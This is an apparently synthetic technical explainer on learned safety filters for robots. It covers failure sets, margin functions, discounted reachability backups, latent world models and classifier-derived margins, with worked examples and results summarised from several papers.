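# Learning what counts as failure: failure sets and margin functions from labels, demonstrations and language

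## What is a failure set, and how does a safety filter use it?

A safety filter is a layer of software between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes, passes most of them on, and replaces or adjusts any that would lead to failure. The controller can be a trained neural network, a planning program or a person with a joystick. The filter needs a description of what counts as failure and a way to predict where an action leads. Engineers have mostly built such filters to prevent collisions, where the description is a one-line formula for distance. Robots that handle food, crockery and loose objects can fail in ways that nobody knows how to write down, so the description has to come from data: labelled images, safe demonstrations, or a picture or sentence that shows what to avoid.

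*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of candy from a table. The failure is candy spilled on the table. If the arm grips the bag by its closed end and yanks upward, the spill becomes certain while every piece is still inside the bag, because neither slowing down nor turning the bag will then keep the candy in. The filter therefore has to work out when the spill will become certain and act before then.

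### The failure set and the unsafe set

The *state* of a system, written $s$, is everything about the robot and its surroundings needed to predict what happens next. A car's state includes its speed as well as its position. The *dynamics*, written $s' = f(s,a)$, give the next state $s'$ when the robot takes an action $a$ in state $s$.

The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened. The *unsafe set* contains the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. Control theorists also call it the backward reachable tube, because they find it by working backwards from the failure. The unsafe set always contains the failure set and is usually larger. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away.

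Nakamura and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets in a simulation where an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, and only a toppled block counts as failure. In one recorded run, the learned failure set contained the state only at time step 28, when the blocks lay flat. The learned unsafe set already contained it at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

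A person can often recognise the failure set by looking, but the unsafe set also depends on what the robot can do. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the unsafe set for a simulated car on a race track. Leaving the track is the same failure at any speed, but the region from which the car can stay on the track shrinks inward from the edges as the speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to brake or turn. Better brakes would enlarge that region without changing the definition of failure.

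### The margin function

To compute with a failure set, we represent it with a *margin function* $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the state $s$ is in the failure set and zero or positive otherwise. The usual choice is the *signed distance*, which is the distance to the nearest failure state when $s$ is outside the failure set, and minus the distance to the nearest non-failure state when $s$ is inside it.

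The failure set determines the sign of a margin function, but the designer partly chooses its size, and many functions have the right sign without being distances. For a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres centred at the origin, Nakamura and colleagues use $\ell = x^2 + y^2 - 0.25$. At one metre from the centre this gives 0.75, while the true distance to the obstacle is 0.5 metres. When there are several ways to fail, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins. Wang and colleagues do this for the car, combining the distance to the track edge with the gaps to its limits on speed and turning rate, so a shortfall of 0.1 metres counts the same as one of 0.1 metres per second.

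### The safety value function

Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey the branch of control theory that gets from the failure set to the unsafe set, known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. It scores a whole future by its worst moment. The *safety value function* is the best such score the robot can achieve from a given state:

$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

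where $\pi$ ranges over all policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and $s_t$ is the state at time $t$. If $V(s)$ is negative, every policy meets a negative margin somewhere along the way, so $s$ is in the unsafe set. If it is zero or positive, some policy avoids failure for good. (Where wind or modelling error matters, Hsu and colleagues add an opponent who picks the worst disturbance at each step.)

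Nobody can check every policy over an endless future. But the worst moment from now on is either this moment or some later one, which gives an equation that looks only one step ahead, the *safety Bellman backup*:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

A small example shows how it works. A robot pushes a mug along a counter through five states. States 1 and 2 are on dry wood, where the robot can either hold the mug still or push it to the next state. States 3 and 4 are on a wet patch, where the mug slides on to the next state whatever the robot does. In state 5 the mug is on the floor, and it stays there. The margin is the signed distance, counted in states. Start with $V = \ell$ as a first guess and apply the backup to all five states at once, repeatedly:

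| State | Can the robot stop the mug? | Margin ℓ (first guess) | After one backup | After two backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dry | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, dry | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, wet | no | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4, wet | no | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5, floor | no | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first backup gives state 4 a value of −1, the smaller of its own margin, 1, and the value of the only state it can lead to, −1. The second backup passes the −1 back to state 3. Further backups change nothing, because in state 2 the robot can choose to hold the mug, which has a value of 3, and the backup takes the better option. The failure set therefore contains only state 5, while the unsafe set contains states 3, 4 and 5. State 3 is unsafe despite its margin of 2 because the robot can no longer save the mug from there.

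For systems with few dimensions, engineers do much the same on a grid. Wang and colleagues' grid for the car's five-dimensional state has about 159 million points. Because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at six dimensions.

### Why the backup needs a discount

Beyond six dimensions one has to learn an approximate value function, usually a neural network that reinforcement learning trains by trial and error. The backup as it stands suits this badly because its equation can have more than one solution. In the mug example, a value of −10 in all five states solves it, since the smaller of $\ell$ and −10 is −10 everywhere, and every state then counts as doomed. Another solution has −1 in states 3 to 5 and −0.5 in states 1 and 2. Holding the mug leads back to the same state, so the backup returns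 −0.5 again, and two safe states count as doomed. The true value function is the largest solution. Starting from $\ell$ finds it here, but a network that starts from an arbitrary guess is not guaranteed to find it.

The remedy that most later work uses comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*. They mix some of the present margin into every backup:

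$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1. It can be read as the probability that the episode continues for another step; with probability $1-\gamma$ it ends now, and the present margin is the final score. Discounting makes the backup a *contraction*, which means that applying it to any two guesses shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. For example, if the guesses are −10 everywhere and −5 everywhere, the plain backup leaves them 5 apart forever, while the discounted backup with $\gamma = 0.9$ leaves them 4.5 apart after one step and brings them closer with each further step. Every starting guess therefore converges to the same unique solution. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned results against analytic and numerical solutions, then tested simulated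 systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, is a close forerunner that also has a contraction and a unique solution.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards or costs over time, so a limit on the expected total holds only on average and can allow an occasional spill. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of limit with reachability. The safety value depends only on the worst moment, so no amount of time without a spill, before or after, makes up for one.

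Discounting can give a doomed state a positive value, so that a filter treats it as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, state 4 of the mug example gets $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$ and state 3 gets $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.52$, so both signs are still correct. With $\gamma = 0.6$, state 4 gets −0.2, but state 3 gets $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-0.2) = 0.68$, which has the wrong sign. State 3 comes out negative only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.78. The error is always in this direction, because mixing in the present margin can raise a value above the true one but never lowers it. The size of the error depends on the size of $\ell$ as well as its sign, which becomes a practical problem once $\ell$ comes from a classifier.

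As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value function, so people often raise $\gamma$ during training. In *λ-Reachability* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues learn safety values for humanoid robots, and they raised $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 in their baseline. They point out that this involves a tradeoff, because $\gamma$ affects both how stable the training is and how accurate the answer is. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that Fisac and colleagues' discount is ad hoc, because it is inserted directly into the backup rather than derived from an objective defined over whole trajectories.

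*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) gives an alternative that preserves the margin's sign. It multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that decays with time, so a negative margin shrinks but never becomes positive. When this method is applied to avoiding failure over an unlimited future, positive margins shrink too. A mug that the robot holds in state 2 scores 3, then 2.7, then 2.43, and the smallest score tends to zero, so the value no longer distinguishes a comfortable state from a marginal one. Most work on learned failure sets still builds on Fisac and colleagues' version.

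### Two ways to intervene

The simplest filter uses $V$ as a switch. It predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and looks up that state's value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest safety value, which Hsu and colleagues call the fallback policy. In the mug example, pushing from state 2 leads to a state with a value of −1, so the robot holds the mug instead.

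The threshold is zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for numerical error and delay. The error introduced by discounting is another good reason to leave some room.

A switch leaves the controller alone for as long as possible, and this is also its weakness. If the controller keeps heading for the boundary of the unsafe set, the filter keeps overriding it at the last moment, and Hsu and colleagues warn of chattering controls and erratic motion. The second kind of filter starts earlier and does less. It looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies a *barrier condition*:

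$$\min_a\ \|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(s,a)) \ \ge\ \beta(h(s)).$$

Here $a_{\text{task}}$ is the controller's proposed action and $h$ is a *control barrier function* (CBF), which is zero or positive on a set the robot can always stay inside. The function $\beta$ sets how much of $h$ the robot must keep from one step to the next. If $\beta(h) = 0.8h$, $h$ can fall from 1 to no lower than 0.8 in one step, or from 0.1 to no lower than 0.08. The robot can still approach the edge of the set, but the allowed decrease in $h$ shrinks as it gets closer. A switch with its threshold at zero would let $h$ fall from 1 to just above 0 in a single step.

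Wang and colleagues show that the undiscounted safety value function is a valid choice of $h$, so the same value function can be used in either filter. The raw margin is a poor substitute for the value function. When they built a barrier function for the race car from the distance to the track edge, without accounting for the limits on the car's acceleration, the function classified many states as safe even though the car could not stay on the track from them.

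A barrier-type filter produced smoother control inputs than a last-resort switch in a comparison involving human drivers, who were also more satisfied with it, according to Princeton University's AI blog. However, the barrier-type filter places stricter requirements on the value function. A switch only checks which side of the threshold a value falls on, while a barrier condition compares values at neighbouring states and works poorly when the margin jumps suddenly. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) addresses this problem for margins learned from images.

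### World models and latent states

All of this assumes that the robot can measure its state and that someone can supply $f$. With a bag of candy, the robot has camera images instead of the state, and no one has a usable formula for how loose candy moves in a soft bag. A *world model* learns substitutes for both from recordings of the robot at work. Its encoder compresses each camera image, together with the robot's joint readings and a summary of what came before, into a list of numbers called the *latent state* $z$. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. The backup then runs on $z$ in place of $s$, and the learning algorithm can try out millions of bad actions inside the model without spilling any real candy. The latent state in Nakamura and colleagues' simulations has 544 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so they use the discounted backup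 with reinforcement learning. The resulting value function can be wrong about situations that the recordings don't cover. When they trained a world model for a simulated car on data that contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if a right turn was the only way to avoid failure, even though the car could have made the turn.

### Where the margin comes from

World models and reinforcement learning make the value function computable in settings where it previously wasn't, but both the backup and the filters take $\ell$ as given. That is reasonable for a collision, where an engineer can measure the gap between two objects, but not for the candy, because the cameras cannot see the pieces inside the bag. Even with the exact position of each piece, it would be very hard to write a formula that separates "spilled" from "not spilled" across every way of handling a soft bag. Nothing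 later in the calculation corrects a wrong $\ell$, because the backup carries its sign back to every state that leads there. People, however, can easily tell from a photograph of the table whether there is candy on it.

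## How does a robot learn a failure set from labelled images?

A neural network can learn to recognise a spill from photographs that people have labelled. Nakamura and colleagues used this method to get a margin function for the candy bag. Their network takes the world model's latent states as input instead of the photographs themselves, because the backup needs a margin for futures that exist only inside the world model and so have no photographs.

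### From recordings to a filter

The robot first needs recordings of itself at work, with camera images, joint readings and actions. Some recordings must include failures, because a classifier can't learn where the failure set begins from safe frames alone, and a world model trained without spills has no basis for predicting one. Someone therefore has to let the robot fail, which does little harm in a simulator or with a bag of candy but rules out this form of the method for failures that are too harmful to stage.

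The world model trains on all of these recordings, which requires no failure labels. A person or a simulator labels frames as failure or not failure, based only on what has happened by that frame. If the arm has begun the yank that will empty the bag but the candy is still inside, the frame is safe. The labeller doesn't need to know anything about the robot's dynamics, because the backup computes which states are doomed. The labeller also doesn't have to judge how close a frame is to failure, which *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* describes as far harder than answering yes or no.

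The encoder then converts each labelled frame into a latent state $z$, and a small neural network learns to output a margin $\ell(z)$ with the right sign. Training minimises a *hinge loss*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{safe}} \text{ReLU}\big(\delta - \ell(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{fail}} \text{ReLU}\big(\delta + \ell(z)\big)$$

Here $\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is a small positive number. A safe frame adds to the loss only when its margin is below $\delta$, and a failure frame only when its margin is above $-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, a safe frame adds 0 to the loss at a margin of 0.3, 0.06 at a margin of 0.04, and 0.3 at a margin of −0.2, where the sign is wrong.

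Without $\delta$, the network could learn nothing and still have zero loss by giving every frame a margin of zero. With $\delta$, that solution has a loss of $2\delta$, and no other constant output does better, so the network can only reduce the loss further by distinguishing the two kinds of frame. The loss is flat beyond $\delta$, so margins of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same loss for a safe frame. The output therefore shows which side of the boundary a frame is on, but very little about how far it is from the boundary.

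Nakamura and colleagues end the network with a tanh function, which keeps every margin between −1 and 1. The margin must be bounded for the discounted backup to have a unique solution.

The rest happens inside the world model, where reinforcement learning reads the margin of each imagined state off the classifier. Two networks learn from these imagined steps. The *critic* estimates $Q(z,a)$, the safety value of taking action $a$ now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The *actor* learns to choose the action with the highest $Q$. The critic's training target is the discounted backup, rewritten for latent states and actions:

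$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{z'}\,Q(z',a')\Big\}$$

When training ends, the critic scores each action that the robot's controller proposes, and the actor serves as the fallback policy.

The $\mathbb{E}$ in this equation is an average over the next latent states $z'$ that the world model predicts could follow action $a$. The safety value still depends on the worst moment in each imagined future, but an uncertain action is now judged by its average outcome rather than its worst. Suppose the world model predicts that an action will spill the candy one time in ten, and the value is −1 if the candy spills and 1 if it doesn't. The average is 0.8, so the action passes comfortably despite the risk of a spill.

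The discount also needs more care here than in the mug example. Suppose failure is certain in $k$ steps, and the classifier assigns a margin of 1 to every frame before the failure and −1 to the failure itself. The discounted value is then $1 - 2\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this value is positive seven steps before the failure, which wrongly marks the state as safe. Nakamura and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9999, so the error occurs only when the failure is more than about 6,900 steps away.

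### What the tests found

The simulated car, which has to avoid a round obstacle, is the only test where the learned unsafe set can be compared with the true one. The car has just three state variables (two for position and one for heading), so a grid solver can compute the true set. The world model and classifier learned from 2,000 trajectories, with failure labels based on the car's true position in the simulator. A *privileged* version of the filter used the true state instead of images. On the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with either kind of error, the image-based filter reached 0.984 and the privileged one 0.987. Most of the image-based filter's mistakes were cautious. It classed 2.1% of states as unsafe when they were safe, and 0.3% as safe when they were unsafe. It kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for the privileged version.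 Learning from images therefore made the filter only slightly worse, at least for a failure this simple.

The block-lifting simulation has a messier failure and much messier physics, but the labels still came from the simulator. A block counted as fallen when it was within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the ground, so this failure can be written as a formula. The test adds contact between the arm and the blocks, which the filter has to handle using only images and joint readings. Over 50 rollouts (complete attempts at the task), the share of attempts in which a block toppled fell from 36% (18 attempts) to 20% (10 attempts) with the filter, and the share that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 80%. If the filter made no difference, a gap in toppled attempts at least this large would still occur about one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but not strong.

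In the recorded run from this simulation, the value function flagged the blocks 14 steps before the classifier did, although nobody had labelled any frame as one where failure was already unavoidable. The early warning came entirely from the backup, which propagated the classifier's output for fallen blocks back through the world model.

Only the candy bag task needed human labels. Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 trajectories on a real arm: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag safely and 150 in which the bag spilled. The lead author then marked the frame in each trajectory where it switched from safe to failure. Frames before the mark were labelled safe, and frames after it were labelled failures. This took about 2.5 hours, or some seven seconds per trajectory. One mark per trajectory is enough because spilled candy stays spilled. A temporary failure, such as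 a hand brushing against a hot pan, would need more marks.

The unfiltered policy spilled candy in about 73% of its 15 rollouts, and the filter reduced spills by 63.6%, which works out to 11 spills without the filter and 4 with it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. The filter failed on bags of M&M's, though. The spill count also doesn't measure whether the robot picked up the bag. In a later experiment, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows a switching filter of this kind preventing the spill by stopping the arm from lifting the bag at all.

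All of these labels were nearly as accurate as labels can be. A simulator records the exact positions of its blocks, and the person who labelled the candy images had designed the experiment and knew exactly what should count as a spill. The tests therefore show that the method can work when the labels are right, but not how quickly it degrades when the labels come from a hurried annotator, several annotators who disagree, or another model. Nakamura and colleagues say they did not characterise the errors of the classifier, the world model or the value function.

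Good labels don't protect against the other two kinds of error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained the same kind of filter for a simulated arm that has to shelve a globe without knocking over a vase. The filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to be kept from falling, which they attribute to errors in the world model.

### Building on pretrained vision features

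A few thousand trajectories is little data for training a vision network from scratch, so it helps to start with one already trained on a huge collection of images. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They compared five ways of turning images into features with pretrained networks, or *backbones*. Two used DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features without human labels. One of these took DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image, and the other took the features of every patch of the image, joined together. The researchers either left each backbone frozen or *fine-tuned* it, which means they let training on the safety task adjust it. The labels again came from simulators.

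They first measured how closely each classifier's output correlated with the true distance to failure, or with the yes/no label where the simulator gave no distance. The correlation was over 0.9 with every backbone for a toy car seen from above, but only 0.44 to 0.77 for a humanoid robot that has to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. Pretrained backbones generally did better than a network trained from scratch, especially after fine-tuning.

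Fine-tuning mattered more for the filter itself, reducing violations in 16 of 18 combinations of backbone and task. With DINOv2's summary vector, the humanoid spent an average of 0.42 time steps per episode in failure, compared with 1.28 when the backbone was frozen and 4.98 with no filter. But some of this safety came from the robot doing less of its task. On a driving task with scattered hazards, the same fine-tuned backbone halved the time in failure, from 61 steps per episode to 31, but the car reached its goal in only 26% of episodes, down from 100%.

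A better classifier did not reliably give a better filter. On the humanoid task, the classifier using all of DINOv2's patch features matched the failure labels more closely than the one using the summary vector. Yet the fine-tuned filter using the patch features left 4.62 failure steps per episode, hardly fewer than with no filter. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the size of the representation is the cause. The patch features come to more than 75,000 numbers per image, and learning a value function over that many is much harder than learning one boundary.

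In the humanoid task, the filter learned from the classifier's output. Where the simulator could supply an exact distance to failure, the filter learned from that instead, so the mismatch in those tasks shows only that features which suit one job may not suit the other. It doesn't show how a classifier's mistakes affect a filter trained on its output.

### Reusing a filter on another robot

Candy on the table is a spill whichever arm dropped it, so a classifier trained on images labelled once might work for every robot. The unsafe set would still change with the arm. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) addresses this by training one value function and one fallback policy on several two-armed robots at once, giving the networks a description of each robot's links and how they move. In simulation, the robots had to do table-top tasks with a drink carton in the way.

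The filter reduced the collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots it had trained on, and to an average of 49.8% on robots it had not. But when the researchers held out the Piper arm from training, the filter raised that robot's collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%.

*CrossSafe* does not test whether a learned failure set carries over to a different arm, because it has no image classifier. Its margin is a signed distance computed from a box around the carton and spheres around the robot. A classifier trained on latent states would be harder to transfer, because a different arm changes the camera images and joint readings that go into those states. The M&M's example suggests that even a smaller change, from one bag of candy to another, can stop a classifier from working.

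### What the image shows and what the latent state keeps

A frame classifier relies on the failure being visible in the image. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* explicitly assumes that the observation alone is enough to tell whether the state is in the failure set. This holds for spilled candy if the camera has a view of the table, but not for heat, which an ordinary camera can't measure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found that a filter with only an ordinary camera failed to stop wax from overheating in 85% of trials, while one that also had an infrared camera always succeeded.

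The classifier can still miss a failure that is visible in the images, because it works on latent states and the encoder may have discarded the relevant detail. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) found a clear case in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with a block somewhere in it. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity, along with camera images in which the block is plainly visible. It is trained to make the next latent state predictable, and it can do this well without recording where the block is.

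To check whether the world model's latent space kept information about the block, they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The two scenes of a pair were about a hundred thousand times closer together in the latent space than unrelated scenes usually were, so no classifier could have separated them in practice, however many labels it was trained on.

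Mootz and colleagues then compared three places where safety labels can enter the training. Their labels describe the outcome of an action (whether the ball hits something during the push or while braking afterwards) rather than a single frame, but the loss of information affects both in the same way. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2% of all hazardous actions, which makes the other error rates comparable:

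| What the labels train | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the unchanged world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The world model itself, along with its usual training | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder beside the world model | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

In the first row, the classifier sits on top of a finished world model. Its filter stayed within the 2% limit overall, but only because most hazards in the data were walls, which the classifier can detect from the ball's position alone. The filter let through 15.3% of the collisions that the block caused. It also rejected nearly a third of safe actions, so the ball often never reached its goal. Adding the labels to the world model's training barely helped. The separate encoder, which learned from the labels alone, retained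 information about the block. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, though it touched walls somewhat more than with the other two filters.

Lost information explains only part of the gap in refusals. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the exact state, including the block's position, it still refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. Part of the encoder's advantage must therefore come from how easily a small network can use its output. The comparison also covers just one maze and one world model. A world model that must reconstruct each camera image would probably be penalised in training for leaving out the block, so it might keep that information.

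Their scene-pair test is easy to repeat before anyone spends hours labelling images. For the candy bag, it would need photographs of the same table with and without a few loose pieces. If the encoder maps both scenes to nearly the same latent state, the encoder has to change first, because more labels won't fix the classifier.

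## How does a yes/no classifier become a signed margin?

Even if the encoder keeps the relevant detail and the classifier labels every frame correctly, the backup still needs a number for each latent state, and a yes/no label determines only the number's sign. The filter's designer has to choose its magnitude. That choice affects how early the filter reacts to a coming failure, and a poor one can make a barrier-type filter behave almost like an on/off switch.

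### Four conversions

The simplest conversion gives every safe state the margin $+a$ and every failure state the margin $-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, often both 1. Chen and colleagues use a constant only on the failure side. Their simulated humanoid has to avoid a moving ball, and its margin (with the sign flipped to match the convention used here) drops to −1 when the ball hits the humanoid. Before contact, the simulator provides the distance to the ball, so the margin can fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the ball approaches. Labelled images don't provide this distance, so both sides of the boundary would get a constant.

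Another option is to use the classifier's raw score as the margin. The hinge loss is flat beyond $\pm\delta$, so it does not determine how large scores become there. Kim and colleagues read such a score as log-odds in one of their filters, so a score of zero means a 50% chance of failure, but the hinge loss does not make the other scores match real probabilities.

Nakamura and colleagues apply tanh to the score. A score of 3 becomes 0.995 and 6 becomes 0.99999, so large scores become almost equal. To keep more of the difference between them, Kim and colleagues multiply the score by 0.1 before applying tanh. A score of 3 then becomes 0.29 and 6 becomes 0.54.

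The last option changes the training itself by adding a penalty that makes the score rise gradually from failure states to safe ones. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* introduces this method as LatentCBF.

### Without a discount, only the sign matters

A state is unsafe when every policy leads to a negative margin at some point, and the size of that margin doesn't matter. If we replaced the margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 in the mug example with 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, or with 100, 0.1, 7, 2 and −0.5, the undiscounted backup would still give negative values only to states 3, 4 and 5. All four conversions therefore produce the same unsafe set, as long as they agree on the signs.

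Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, use a critic that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", with no size, and train it without a discount. The undiscounted equation has several solutions, as it does for ordinary margins, but they prove that in all but one of them the robot can stay forever within the set of states marked safe. The remaining solution marks every state as unsafe.

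Such a solution can still be too cautious. In the mug example, the correct solution marks states 1 and 2 as safe, but marking only state 1 as safe also satisfies the equation. Holding the mug in state 2 leads back to state 2, which this solution already marks as unsafe, so nothing contradicts that label. To keep training away from the solution that marks every state as unsafe, Castellano and colleagues add examples known to be safe. In a preliminary test on a simulated pendulum, their critic did better than one trained with Fisac and colleagues' discounted backup. Their theory assumes a finite list of actions and no randomness in the dynamics, assumptions that fit poorly with a robot arm that has an uncertain world model.

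### With a discount, the size matters too

Most latent filters do use the discounted backup, and there the constants $a$ and $b$ affect which states count as unsafe. Take a doomed state that is $N$ steps from failure, with a margin of $a$ at every step until then and $-b$ at the failure itself. Write $V_N$ for its discounted value. At the failure, $V_0 = -b$. One step earlier or more, the next value is always smaller than $a$, so the minimum in the backup picks the next value:

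$$V_N = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,V_{N-1}.$$

Subtracting both sides from $a$ gives $a - V_N = \gamma\,(a - V_{N-1})$. The gap between the value and $a$ starts at $a+b$ and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from failure, so

$$V_N = a - (a+b)\,\gamma^N.$$

This value is negative only while $\gamma^N$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives the earlier expression $1 - 2\gamma^k$. In that case, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the value is −0.03 at 13 steps before failure and +0.02 at 14 steps, so a filter with its threshold at zero gives 13 steps of warning.

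The number of warning steps depends on the ratio of $b$ to $a$, and a classifier that makes no mistakes can have almost any ratio. The table shows how much the warning varies at $\gamma = 0.95$, even though the signs in every row are correct for all states.

| How the margin is set | Margin before failure | Margin at failure | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constants | 1 | −1 | 13 |
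| Raw scores, high on safe states | 3 | −0.3 | 1 |
| Raw scores, strongly negative on failures | 0.3 | −3 | 46 |
| The scores 3 and −0.3 after tanh | 0.995 | −0.291 | 5 |
| The scores 0.3 and −3 after tanh | 0.291 | −0.995 | 28 |
| A graded margin | falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the last 20 steps | −1 | 19 |

Raw scores are the riskiest choice because the warning can range from 1 to 46 steps with no change in the training loss. Tanh narrows the range by making large scores nearly equal. Multiplying the scores by 0.1 before applying tanh undoes much of this. For example, scores of 3 and −0.3 become 0.291 and −0.030, and the warning drops back to one step. A larger $\delta$ in the hinge loss also helps. If training keeps the absolute value of every squashed margin between 0.75 and 1, the warning is between 10 and 16 steps. The graded margin does better than fixed constants because the states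 just before the failure already have low margins, which lower the value.

One remedy is to raise the filter's threshold. With fixed constants of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, a threshold of 0.3 extends the warning from 13 steps to 20. In this idealised case the higher threshold causes no false alarms, since a state from which the robot can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 1. Even a threshold of 0.99 would be correct, and it would give 103 steps of warning. But a learned critic can't reliably distinguish 1 from 0.988, the value of a state 100 steps from failure.

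Akametalu and colleagues derive a threshold that works for any margin that never exceeds a limit $L$. Their discounted value has the same formula as above when the safe margin is constant at $L$. They show that no single threshold on this value marks the true edge of the unsafe set. A threshold of zero misses some unsafe states, but a threshold of $L(1-\gamma^\tau)$ catches them all if every failure arrives within $\tau$ steps. For $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\tau = 20$, this threshold is 0.64. It is higher than the 0.3 that sufficed above because it also covers failures whose margin is barely below zero. With graded margins, it also rejects safe states that have to pass close to a failure.

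The other remedy is to raise $\gamma$. LatentCBF uses 0.995, which gives 138 steps of warning for margins of 1 and −1, but learning is slower. When $a = b$, the warning runs out once $\gamma^N$ falls below one half. Each round of backups may shrink the error in an initial guess only by a factor of $\gamma$, so halving that error can take 14 rounds at 0.95 and 139 rounds at 0.995. The number of rounds can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the length of the warning.

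### Backups that keep the correct unsafe set

Several groups have looked for a way out of this tradeoff. The backup that El-Hajj and colleagues propose discounts only the next value:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

They prove that it is a contraction. A doomed state $N$ steps from failure has the value $-b\gamma^N$, which is negative for every $N$, so the unsafe set stays correct. They checked this on a simulated car that has to avoid a round region, using a tanh-squashed margin and a $\gamma$ of about 0.951. The boundary where the learned value changes sign matched the one from an undiscounted grid solver well. The test had only three state variables and used the exact dynamics. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training must converge when a neural network stands in for the value function.

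The correct sign in El-Hajj and colleagues' version may also be of limited use. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $b = 1$, a state 100 steps before failure has a value of −0.006, while a state that can stay safe forever has a value of 0. A critic with an error of 0.01 could confuse the two. In Fisac and colleagues' version, the gap between these states is $(a+b)\gamma^N$, or 0.012 when $a = b = 1$, which is twice as large. The gap shrinks at the same rate in both versions as failure gets further away, although El-Hajj and colleagues' version places zero correctly within it. Their version also rules out a safety buffer, since any threshold above zero would reject every state.

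Setting $a = 0$ in Fisac and colleagues' backup gives the same behaviour, because both equations then reduce to $\gamma$ times the next value for every non-failure state. This makes both the ratio $b/a$ and the warning infinite.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* instead changes the objective from the worst moment on a trajectory to a running cost summed along it, and proves that the resulting value is negative exactly on the unsafe set. This brings the problem closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, which sums rewards over time. The experiments cover one classical benchmark.

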